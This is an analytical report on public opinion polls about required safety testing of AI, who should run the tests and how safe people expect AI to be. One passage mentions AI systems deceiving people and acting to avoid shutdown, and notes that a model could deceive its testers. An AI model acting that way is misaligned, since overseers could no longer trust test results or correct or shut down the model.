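In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked a national sample of 1,202 adults about the same kind of test. The test would check that programs used in areas such as healthcare, banking and criminal justice don't break the law, discriminate or have security holes. Unusually, respondents read a short briefing and judged arguments for and against the test before making a decision. Between 59% and 69% found the opposing arguments convincing, including one that so much caution would hurt innovation, yet 84% of Republicans and 81% of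 Democrats backed the test. If independents answered similarly, at least four in ten people must have found an opposing argument convincing and supported the test anyway. This is the best evidence that people can still support government testing after seriously considering the arguments against it, although it concerns decision-making software and not frontier models.

Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, contains a smaller error about the Quinnipiac poll. It reported support for "independent safety benchmarks", but Quinnipiac's own release uses the word "standards". In AI, a benchmark is a test with a fixed set of tasks and a score, so the change turned a question about rules into one about testing.

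The public also seems to want tests for more than the dangers official testers concentrate on. The Institute for Family Studies found that 87% wanted AI evaluated for its effects on children and families, almost the same share as for national security. When it listed 11 kinds of harm in random order, including damage to mental health, loss of privacy and scams, majorities wanted tests for every one. Some of that support surely comes from how easy it is to say yes to each item in a list.

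### Party and age

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Democrats were 12 points more likely than Republicans to prefer a formal review process over relying on companies, and 12 points more likely to want a focus on safety review. The gaps on some questions about bans were larger. The institute calls the party differences negligible and puts the widest at 11 points, on export controls, but its chart of these differences leaves out both review questions. Chance could produce a gap of around ten points between groups of this size, so the 12-point gaps are modest evidence of a real difference. Even so, at least 61% of Republicans favored oversight on each of the eight questions.

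Which party's voters are more supportive depends on the question. Democrats were more supportive on all five questions that made voters choose between two approaches. Republicans were slightly or clearly more supportive on the two that described what the federal government or the White House was already doing or considering. Loyalty to a Republican president may explain this. The Institute for Family Studies poll is consistent with that explanation. When the question presented vetting as a White House proposal, 90% of Trump voters supported it, compared with 79% of Harris voters. When the pollsters asked about evaluations for national security and family well-being without mentioning the White House, the two groups were equally supportive.

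People are more divided over what the government has done so far. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Democrats may be judging Trump as much as AI policy. Only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans thought it had done too much.

Young adults are less enthusiastic about testing. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, half of voters under 35 preferred required review to a voluntary process, compared with 65% of all voters. Verasight found that 63% of people aged 65 and over strongly supported publishing test results, compared with 47% of those under 30.

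### Campaigners and neutral pollsters

Readers may reasonably suspect that groups campaigning for regulation get the answers they want from their polls. The AI Policy Institute says in *New Polling* (2026) that it educates policymakers and the public about an "urgent need" in AI policy. It wrote both sides of the arguments that the voters it polled read. A company opposed to testing might have chosen a more frightening objection, such as China taking the lead while American models wait for approval.

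Yet the institute's figures for testing, 59% to 71%, are lower than those from pollsters with no cause to promote. Verasight found 89% support for independent review, and Quinnipiac found 86% for independent standards. The institute included objections and an unsure option in its questions, which seems to have lowered its figures more than any bias in the wording raised them. The Institute for Family Studies and Demand Progress reported higher figures, but they also asked simpler questions. Sponsorship probably matters most after the poll, when an organisation chooses which number to put in the headline.

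Neutral pollsters using better samples find similar attitudes, though they have mostly asked about regulation in general. Quinnipiac normally contacts people at random, and for its July 2026 poll, interviewers called random landline and mobile numbers. In Annenberg's survey of 1,320 adults from a panel recruited by probability methods, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% thought it had done too much. The Annenberg survey had no question on testing.

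Fox News reported in May that 77% of registered voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. In October, most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). The same week, Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC finding that eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. In 2025, Gallup had found that respondents preferred safety rules to faster development.

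These results make it unlikely that campaigners invented the demand for oversight. They are only indirect evidence that the public wants required testing, because a person can want regulation without having an opinion on whether it should include tests. Among questions asked by neutral pollsters, Verasight's is the closest to the proposals in Congress. However, its panel mixes people recruited at random with people recruited through online advertising, and the question had no "unsure" option. No poll has yet combined a probability sample, a clear description of required testing and an "unsure" option.

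### Questions that assume tests work

Many later polls have used wording similar to the 2023 survey's "to ensure it is safe". The AI Policy Institute's bill would require tests "to ensure these systems cannot be weaponized by bad actors". The Maryland survey described a government test to ensure that AI programs don't break the law. Demand Progress asked whether companies should have to prove that their systems are safe. This requirement goes further than testing, and the question assumes that such proof is possible. A respondent who believes that no company could prove its system safe might answer yes in the hope of stopping all releases.

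The arguments that the AI Policy Institute gave to opponents have a similar gap. Its critics of testing warned about slower innovation, red tape and government control, but none argued that the tests might miss the danger. Supporters promised that tests would catch serious risks or prevent large-scale harm. Voters who doubted that the tests would work therefore had no obvious answer to give. Some may have opposed the bill because they thought it useless, and others may have supported it because a poor test seemed better than none.

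People seem to support required testing even without a promise that it will find problems, however. Verasight found the highest support of all when it asked about having independent evaluators review the most powerful systems before deployment, without claiming that the review would find anything. Participants in the study by Hou and colleagues expected testing, on average, to prevent problems only to a small or moderate extent. If the wider public has similar expectations, a large share of the people who want required tests must not think they work very well.

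A pollster could cheaply test whether support for the requirement depends on belief in the tests by varying the critics' argument in the question. Half the sample would read the usual objection about slowing innovation, and the other half would read that current tests miss many dangerous abilities and that a pass could give false reassurance. If support fell much further in the second group, it would depend on belief in testing. If it barely moved, people would be supporting the requirement for other reasons, such as wanting companies to answer to someone outside them.

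## How views on testing relate to views on regulation, pauses and bans

People who want the law to require AI testing seem to want it mainly because they think AI is dangerous, and much less because they think tests work. The evidence for this is indirect, because no survey so far appears to have asked the same people both how much tests can find and what the law should require.

### Three reasons to want required testing

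A person might support a testing law out of confidence, precaution or distrust. Confidence means thinking that tests find most dangers. Precaution means thinking that tests may fail but that some check is better than none. Distrust means thinking that companies will release unsafe models unless somebody restrains them. Each reason predicts something different:

| Reason | Who should support required testing most | What should weaken support | Likely view of a pause or ban |
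|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | People who think tests find most dangers | Learning that tests miss dangers | Unnecessary for models that pass |
| Precaution | People who think AI could do serious harm | Learning that AI is less dangerous than they feared | Better than having no check |
| Distrust | People who trust AI companies least | Companies behaving well without being forced to | Worth having if rules can't restrain companies |

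Many people will have more than one reason for wanting tests. Ruth, the invented lift inspector, wants them partly out of precaution and partly because she distrusts the companies.

### Voters prefer rules to a ban, and a ban to nothing

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a ban on more powerful AI, mandatory guardrails, and no regulation, two at a time. The ban would have made it illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe. Guardrails easily beat no regulation, and the two pairings that included the ban came out like this:

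| Choice | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or a ban | 66% to 21% | 64% to 26% | 69% to 18% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% |

At least 42% of voters (63 minus 21) therefore chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it over guardrails. The AI Policy Institute concludes that these voters were rejecting an unregulated industry more than they were asking for a ban, which seems right. We would also expect this result if voters were being cautious, since they chose whichever check was offered.

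But precaution alone doesn't explain why voters preferred guardrails to the ban by such a wide margin. Someone who greatly feared AI and thought rules were useless should have chosen the ban both times. Most voters must expect guardrails to do some good, or value future AI enough to accept the risk. Neither option mentioned testing, but the wording also made guardrails look dependable. Voters read that models "would have to incorporate guardrails to address extreme risks", with no suggestion that the guardrails might fail.

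The ban is harder to interpret because it would end once research proved the systems safe. Voters could see it as anything from a delay of a few years to a permanent ban, depending on how soon, if ever, they think researchers could prove this.

In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. Since 66% preferred guardrails to a ban, at least 48% of voters must have held both views. They may have thought that "smarter than humans" meant a distant system, while the ban would start with the next model. Or they may have agreed with a principle that sounded sensible, then hesitated over a law that would enforce something like it. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a poll with a similar result, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

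### Pausing until something happens

Several pollsters have asked about a conditional pause, and the condition seems to make little difference to support. If people wanted a pause because they had confidence in testing, a condition about testing should attract more support than other conditions.

Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% of respondents to a survey in the summer of 2025 favoured a pause "until stronger regulations are in place". That autumn, 64% of respondents to a survey for the Future of Life Institute supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. In August 2026, Just Capital, a non-profit that studies what the public expects of large companies, found that 72% supported slowing or pausing development so that each model release could be evaluated more carefully. The surveys differed in date, sample and wording,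 so the eight-point range is weak evidence of how the conditions affected support. Many respondents were probably reacting more to the idea of slowing down than to what would end the pause.

Support for a pause or ban is much lower when respondents choose between it and other policies. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 30% chose to stop development until somebody can evaluate the systems' safety. Only 21% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute preferred a ban to guardrails.

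The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. 73% of respondents supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and about as many supported regulation like that for medicines, with extensive testing before release. At least 37% must have supported both slow development and an immediate pause, although companies can't do both at once.

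Respondents could support as many approaches as they liked, and some supported opposing ones. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm's fuller account of the survey, shows that heavy regulation was the most popular approach among people who work in AI, but 52% of them also supported unrestricted development. The 73% and 64% are therefore better evidence that people generally want caution than that they favor a particular way of achieving it.

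Another question in the survey is better evidence of whether people think AI can be shown to be safe. It asked about "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed them. For expert-level AI, 40% wanted development to wait until the AI is proven safe and controllable, and 17% wanted it never to happen. For superhuman AI, about 34% wanted to wait and 30% said never. People who wanted to wait apparently believe some evidence could satisfy them. Those who said never may doubt this, or they may have objections that safety tests can't address. For example, 63% thought a massive concentration of wealth and power was a good reason not to develop expert-level AI.

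The firm also quizzed respondents on what AI can already do, including whether it can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. High scorers favoured medicine-style regulation over every other approach, while it wasn't among the top three for low scorers. If people wanted testing mainly because they were confident in it, those who know that AI can deceive should be less keen on it. But the high scorers may not have considered that a model could also deceive its testers. They were also older and better educated than average, which could itself affect their views on regulation.

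### Wanting evaluation without expecting to trust the result

Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* comes closer to separating the reasons, because it asked about trust as well as policy. It found that 72% supported slowing down to allow more careful evaluation, while 55% said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models. So at least 17% of Americans, or about a quarter of those in favor, supported a slowdown without expecting it to increase their trust. Precaution or distrust explains their answer more easily than confidence does.

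The survey also provides some evidence of confidence in evaluation. Among people who use AI every day, 78% wanted the slowdown and 72% said it would increase their trust, so most of them seem to expect evaluation to achieve something. But a slowdown might also reassure people for reasons unrelated to evaluation, such as giving schools and employers time to adjust.

When Just Capital asked supporters of a pause which concern they most wanted addressed during it, 21% named data privacy and security, 20% named safety or loss of control, and 16% named accuracy. Testers can examine all of these to some extent. Another 20% named job losses or society's overreliance on AI, which tests of a model can do little about. The remaining 23% named no concern. Just Capital polled 1,000 adults online in a single day and did not select them at random, so small differences between these figures mean little.

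### People who trust AI want rules too

In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological leadership, asked adults to choose between safety rules and speed. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. Another 9% wanted development to go as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and the rest were unsure. In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 voters chose caution over speed when given a similar choice.

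Of those who preferred to keep the rules, 30% trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 56% of those who preferred speed. The group that preferred speed is so small that it would be misleading to conclude from this comparison that distrust of AI is behind the demand for rules.

A better way to check is to start from what people think of AI and see how many want rules. Overall, 31% of adults trusted AI. Those who trusted it and wanted rules made up 80% × 30%, or 24% of all adults. That gives:

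- Among people who trusted AI, 24 ÷ 31, or about 77%, wanted to keep the rules.
- Among everyone else, 56 ÷ 69, or about 81%, wanted to keep the rules.

People who trusted AI were about as likely as others to want rules, but they were more likely to want AI developed quickly (about 16%, compared with 6% of the others). These figures are approximate because they were calculated from percentages that Gallup had rounded.

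In the same survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. At least 59% must therefore have wanted both American leadership and safety rules that might slow it down.

A recent change in party opinion also suggests that views of AI and views of regulation are largely separate. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of people confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The parties were closer on strict regulation, which 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans favoured.

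Gallup and Rutgers both asked about trust in AI, which is different from trust in tests. A person can distrust AI and still think that tests expose its faults very well. However, people who trusted AI were not much less interested in rules than people who distrusted it, which suggests that distrust is not the only reason people want rules.

People can remain cautious about a system even when told that it works. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March who should read medical scans if an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human. Most respondents (81%) chose a combination of AI and a human, and only 3% chose AI alone. Some may have reasoned that two readers catch more mistakes than one, but evidently most wanted a second check on a system that had already passed a demanding test.

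### Perceived danger predicts support best

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), the largest of these studies, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. Respondents said whether AI requires regulation, then chose between two imaginary proposals for regulating it, nine times. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they were national or international. This randomisation let the researchers measure how much each feature changed people's choices.

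People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other features. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US. It was weaker in India, and in China it could be due to chance.

People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to say that it requires regulation, and they more strongly favored safety over innovation. People who thought AI's consequences for society were unpredictable also favored safety more strongly. The researchers didn't test whether this belief predicts support for regulation in general.

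People who find AI unpredictable leaned further towards safety, which fits precaution better than confidence in testing. A test is partly an attempt to predict how a model will behave after release, so these people might be expected to put less faith in testing. The link is loose, however, because someone could find AI's effects on jobs or politics impossible to predict and still think that engineers can test a model for dangerous abilities. In addition, the proposals mentioned safety, not testing.

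Lundgren and Tallberg found less evidence that distrust leads people to want regulation. After they accounted for perceived risk and other differences, people with little trust in technology firms were no more likely than others to want regulation. Trust in government made no clear difference either. People who distrusted technology firms did have a stronger preference for governments to write the rules, so distrust seems to affect who people want in charge more than whether they want regulation. But if distrust of a company makes people think its products are dangerous, this analysis leaves out part of the effect of distrust, because it compares people who see the same level of danger.

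*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI development. When the researchers accounted for perceived risk, this link shrank by about half, and trust in companies no longer predicted opposition to bans. Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both slowing development and bans.

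### The closest anyone has come to asking about both

The 2023 survey also comes closest to measuring confidence directly. It included questions on whether governments have the power to regulate AI and enforce the rules effectively, and whether people supported slowing AI development or banning some advanced forms of it. Believing that regulation can work is similar to believing that testing can work, although the survey didn't mention tests.

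Bullock and colleagues combined the two questions about government power with one about trust in governments into a single score. They found that people with higher scores were more supportive of slowing and bans, and suggested that this is because people believe government agencies can provide effective oversight. But the relationship appeared only after they adjusted for trust in companies and in AI. Without adjustment, the score had almost no correlation with support for slowing (−0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1) or for bans (−0.01).

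The published figures also allow an estimate for the two questions about power alone. Trust in governments correlated at −0.28 with support for slowing. For the combined score to be −0.05, the questions about power must have had an average correlation of about +0.06. The same calculation for bans gives about +0.07. So people who think governments can regulate AI effectively are barely more likely to want these restrictions. Perceived risk correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing and 0.64 with support for bans.

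This is some evidence that confidence in regulation isn't the main reason people want restrictions, but it isn't decisive. People who are very confident in regulation might see no need for a ban, which would weaken the correlation even if their confidence made them more supportive of required testing.

Many people also want the government to act on AI but have little trust in those who would do it. Labow reported that 39% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI well, while eight in ten wanted the government to make human control a priority, so at least 19% must have held both views. In an earlier survey of 2,000 Americans, Zhang and Dafoe found that respondents thought it important to manage all 13 AI problems listed but had only low to moderate trust in the institutions that would manage them.

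*Understanding support for AI regulation*, by Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), reports a 2023 German telephone survey in which support for legal requirements depended strongly on what people thought of the EU's planned AI rules. This does not show that support depends on whether people think regulation works, because the survey asked whether the rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. The answers measure how much regulation people want, which is close to what the researchers were trying to explain.

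Hou and colleagues measured belief in testing but did not ask about regulation. The Future of Life Institute came close to measuring both in its survey. It asked respondents which policies they supported and how likely advanced AI is to cause significant harm if companies develop it "without proper safeguards", but not how likely harm would be with proper safeguards. The difference between those two answers would show how much each respondent expects safeguards to reduce the risk.

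The best clue so far may be how people respond to learning about AI's dangers. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, reading about those dangers lowered people's confidence in testing. Cremaschi and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that support for regulation tends to rise when people learn about specific risks. These findings come from different people and different materials. But if the same reading has both effects, it raises support for regulation while lowering confidence in testing, even though lower confidence would predict less support.

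## Whom people trust to do the testing

More Americans want independent experts to test AI than want the government or the developers to do it. Gallup appears to be the only pollster that has asked people who should run safety tests. Other pollsters have asked whom people trust to regulate AI or make decisions about it, which are broader jobs than testing.

### Who should run the tests

Vigers and Lall reported that in Gallup's 2025 survey, 72% said independent experts should run safety tests before release, 48% said the government should, and 37% said each company should. These figures add up to 157% because many people chose more than one tester. At least 20% (72 + 48 − 100) wanted both experts and the government to run tests.

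Choosing a tester also doesn't necessarily mean trusting it. Some of the 37% who chose companies may have thought that a manufacturer should check its own product first, even if someone else checks it again.

Gallup surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. The summary in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) describes trust in AI as low and largely unchanged, but gives no new result on who should run the tests. Separate research by Gallup and Bentley University found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. If Gallup asked again who should test AI, fewer people might choose the companies.

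Several other organisations have asked about trust more generally. Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI, surveyed 2,036 people for *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025). *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports a survey in which people could pick up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI. Leodex's *64% of Americans Fear AI Job Loss, Only 15% Trust AI Companies* reports some results from Anthropic's survey of the American public.

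| Survey | Question | Independent experts | Government | AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Who should run safety tests? | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Fathom, August–September 2025 | How much do you trust each to ensure proper guardrails? | 56% | 42% (federal agencies) | 50% |
| Anthropic, in Leodex | Whom do you trust to make decisions about AI? | 43% | Not reported | 15% |
| Navigator, October 2026 | Which three do you most trust to regulate AI? | 48% | 33% (a new federal AI agency) | 21% |

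Experts come first in every row, but the percentages can't be compared between rows because the surveys asked the question differently. Fathom's respondents rated each body separately and could trust all of them, while Navigator's could pick only three. Of Navigator's respondents, 17% trusted none of the bodies listed.

### Few people object to experts

The headline figures overstate how strongly people trust independent experts, who seem to lead mainly because few people distrust them completely. In Fathom's survey, 22% trusted independent experts "a lot", about the same as the 20% who trusted technology companies "a lot". But only 11% had no trust at all in the experts, compared with 20% for the companies and 24% for federal agencies.

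Republicans trusted independent experts only slightly more than technology companies, 56% to 55%. Experts led companies by nine points among Democrats and by seven among independents.

Fathom's summary also makes the government look less trusted than it was. It reports that only 35% trust "the federal government", but in the detailed results that figure is for elected officials in Washington. More respondents, 42%, trusted federal agencies, which would be much more likely to run or supervise tests.

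Fathom's 50% for technology companies looks high next to other results. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 24% of Americans had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had little or none. The two pollsters used similar answer scales, and the gap is far too large to be due to chance. People may trust a company's engineers to build guardrails but distrust its chief executive. Gallup's research with Bentley University suggests that trust probably also fell during the year between the polls.

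Some of the distrust concerns companies' motives. In its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight reminded people that AI companies had proposed regulations for their own industry, and asked what the proposals were for. Of those surveyed, 43% thought they were mainly designed to benefit the companies by favouring established players, 9% thought they were mainly designed to protect the public, 15% thought both motives mattered equally, and the rest weren't sure. This could be a problem for companies such as OpenAI that ask Congress for mandatory tests, because many people may assume the tests would be designed to suit them.

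People don't see AI companies as uniquely harmful, however. In the same survey, 37% thought AI companies did more harm than good and 27% thought the opposite. The figures were similar for oil and gas companies (40% and 25%) and much worse for social media companies (51% and 16%).

### What people seem to mean by "independent"

Fathom also held four online focus groups in August 2025, with Republican and independent voters in Ohio and Democratic and Republican voters in California. Among the participants it quotes, a Californian Democrat said that legislators "aren't AI experts", and an Ohio independent called the federal government very slow. Another Ohio independent described the people who run AI companies as "fueled by money, ego, and staying the richest people in the world".

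These participants doubted the government's competence and the companies' motives. An "independent expert" sounds like someone with neither problem, which could explain why the phrase is so popular.

Some participants included the government or the industry in the oversight they wanted. One suggested an administration or independent company "looking out for our best interest". Another wanted a bipartisan committee to set the rules while developers built the systems. A third listed governments, regulators, technology companies and researchers, with the government making sure that everyone followed the rules. Different people may take "independent" to mean free of commercial interests, controlled by neither political party, or not controlled by any single group.

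Fathom chose which remarks to publish, so we can't tell from them how common each view is. None of the participants it quotes discusses safety testing. Their remarks help explain what people want from an overseer, but not what people think a tester would do or what a model would have to do to pass.

### Wanting required tests without trusting the government

Only a government can require every company to have its models tested, but many people who want such a requirement don't trust the government to handle AI. In a 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

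Pew and Fathom both found slightly more distrust of government than of companies. But when people are asked which should be in charge, more choose the government. In the AI Policy Institute survey, voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Verasight found that 49% wanted the government to have the final say in disputes over AI safety and only 15% wanted companies to have it, even though the company option included a reason for choosing it, that companies "understand the technology better than regulators".

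These results are compatible if people treat trust and authority as separate matters. A person may think a company knows more about its model than any official does, and still not want the company to decide whether the model is safe to sell. That person may prefer to leave the decision to officials, even if they are slow and poorly informed, because they don't normally profit from the sale.

Neither of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's 2026 surveys asked about testing or testers, but in the spring survey, 52% said the federal government should take the lead on regulating AI, 15% said the states should, and 33% were unsure. In the same survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, about the same share as in the summer. These people evidently want the government to act, whatever they think of its record.

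Verasight also asked about a June 2026 dispute between the government and Anthropic over whether a new model was safe. Asked whom they trusted more to judge the model, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and the rest chose the only other option, that they didn't know enough to say. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that Republicans chose the government over Anthropic by 38% to 9%. Democrats also trusted the government more, despite the Trump administration's part in the dispute.

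Trust in a government tester would probably depend on who was president. AP-NORC (2026) found that between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49%, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. If trust in a federal agency's test results followed the same pattern, an election could change who believed them even if the tests stayed the same.

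### Letting the government set the rules and others do the tests

The government could require tests without relying on its own testers. It could decide what companies must test for and what happens if a model fails, and leave the testing to outside experts.

Gallup's survey offers some evidence that people would accept government safety rules with testing by independent experts. In the survey, 80% of respondents wanted government safety rules, but only 48% wanted the government to run tests. At least 32% therefore wanted government rules without choosing the government as a tester. Some of them must have chosen independent experts, since only 28% of all respondents did not.

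Support for letting the government block unsafe models fits the same arrangement. Verasight's question didn't specify who would find the risk, so people who agreed could have imagined officials, outside experts or the company itself doing the tests. At least three in ten supported this power but didn't choose the government to have the final say in safety disputes.

Of the three bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act comes closest to this division. People might still disagree about how much the experts should decide. Expert estimates of how often a safeguard fails can't settle how many failures are acceptable. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), Americans thought, on average, that policy debates should focus 57% on science and 42% on the public's values.

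Fathom promotes a voluntary scheme for checking AI systems. A government would set safety goals and license private bodies called independent verification organisations, and companies could choose to have one check their systems. A company that passed would earn a public mark of trust and, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, clearer legal standing. Fathom's *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that 67% of Americans had a positive impression of the scheme and 17% had a negative one.

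That is weaker evidence than it looks, because few respondents can have known about the scheme beforehand, and they were probably reacting to a description from an organisation that wants it adopted. Most voters also prefer required review, but participation in this scheme would be voluntary, so a developer that expected to fail could opt out.

Fathom's later survey, *AI Governance*, found less agreement when checks would delay a product's release. On protecting children, the public was split between requiring verification before launch and allowing faster release with monitoring afterwards. People who like the idea of independent verification may therefore disagree about whether a product should have to wait for it.

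Another option is a regulator set up by law but independent of ministers and industry. In Britain, 89% of people polled by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers, TechRound reported. This suggests that many people are happy for a public body to hold power over AI companies if it seems independent enough. But the poll can't show whether they would still support the regulator if there were a dispute over its budget or who appoints its leaders.

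Some Americans would prefer shared control. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 and asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a partnership between several countries or one between government and business. The question was about running AI systems, not testing them, and the options didn't include independent experts or non-profits.

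The survey also asked how important it was to monitor the most capable systems, on a scale of up to 10. Each extra point raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%, and the odds of choosing the US government by about 12%. It lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9%. Sargent and colleagues controlled for age, income, sex and views on competition with China. People who care most about oversight seem more willing to give the job to governments, especially several governments together, and less willing to leave it to companies.

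Publishing the test results would reduce the need to trust any single tester, because rivals, academics and journalists could look for mistakes. Verasight found as much support for publication as for independent review, but its question didn't mention drawbacks, such as giving criminals a guide to a model's dangerous abilities. Most people would still have to rely on somebody else to interpret the results. AP-NORC found that only 37% of Americans think it is easy to know whether information is true, and a technical report on a model's hacking skills would be harder to judge than most news.

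### Who pays the experts, and what they can see

"Independent experts" is an attractive label, but it doesn't name a real organisation. Respondents can imagine people who are knowledgeable, honest and free of outside pressure, and compare them with a government and companies whose faults are familiar. Navigator described its experts as outside both the government and the AI industry, which excludes the two most obvious sources of funding and much of the expertise, which is in industry.

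Real evaluators are harder to classify. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. That experience could make a tester better at finding faults, but a critic might think it ties the tester too closely to the company. No major poll seems to have asked whether people trust METR, Apollo Research or CAISI by name. Most people would probably have no opinion, since few Australians had heard of their own country's AI Safety Institute.

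A tester's funding could matter more than its past. A tester that the developer chooses and pays may lose the next contract if it reports too many problems. Under the September accord, for example, the companies hire their own auditors. Government funding removes the incentive to underreport problems but exposes the tester to political pressure. Philanthropic funding avoids both problems, although donors may have strong views about AI. Fathom depends on philanthropists and refuses corporate donations, but it still has a policy to promote.

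An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can affect their results. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, economists had auditors assigned at random and paid from a common fund, and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported pollution more honestly, and their factories then polluted less. The economists changed several things at once, so the source of payment may not explain the whole improvement. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a regulator could assign the testers.

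Even an evaluator that refuses payment needs access to the model. In 2025, METR said that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepted free access and computing credits. A tester who can only type questions into the finished product will learn less than one who can also use a version that doesn't refuse requests, read the model's written reasoning and see the developer's own test results. Testers also need enough time. METR said that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time in 2025 and that more effort might have brought out better performance.

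A company that can withdraw testers' access or stop them from publishing has influence over them even if it doesn't pay them. Testers can ask for better terms, but only a law can require every developer to grant them. People who want independent experts because they distrust the government may therefore still need the government to pass such a law.

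## How safe people expect AI to be, and how much testing that would take

In a 2025 survey, nearly all Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as flying. Showing by testing alone that a system met that standard would take about 90 million trials that resemble real use, without a single failure. Driverless cars have a good measured safety record, and a longer one than most AI products, but most Americans still don't want to ride in them.

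### The airline standard

Researchers at the University of Queensland questioned 933 Australians for their Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA). *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Noetel puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million, or about 150 deaths a year. These two figures are consistent if the risk is per passenger trip, since airlines carry nearly five billion passengers a year, and one in 30 million of those is about 160 people.

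Noetel's article doesn't quote the survey question, and its wording could have affected the answers a good deal. Few people know how often planes crash, so "as safe as flying" may mean little more to respondents than "very safe". Respondents also seem unlikely to ask for AI that is more dangerous than a plane.

According to the article, experts think AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than this standard, and AI experts think it is 30,000 times riskier. Noetel compares the lower figure to five Boeing Dreamliners crashing every day. With about 330 people on each plane, those crashes would kill about 600,000 people a year, which is 4,000 times 150. The ratio therefore compares expected deaths per year, not the risk each time somebody uses AI.

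Noetel cites forecasts of a 2% to 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. These match the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament that defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions, gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe, which included a 0.38% chance of human extinction. Counting 8 billion deaths for extinction and 0.8 billion for any lesser catastrophe, and spreading them over 75 years, gives:

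(0.38% × 8 billion + 1.75% × 0.8 billion) ÷ 75 ≈ 590,000 deaths a year

That is about 3,900 times aviation's 150. The AI experts in the tournament gave 12% and 3%, which works out to about 28,000 times aviation's figure. Both results are so close to the published ratios that Noetel's team probably used a similar calculation.

If so, the ratio depends heavily on its assumptions. About two-thirds of the 4,000 comes from the 0.38% chance of extinction, a judgement nobody can check against past cases, whereas the 150 aviation deaths are a count. If every catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, the ratio would fall to about 1,500. The forecasts also cover every AI system anyone might build by 2100, while many respondents were probably thinking of the AI they use now.

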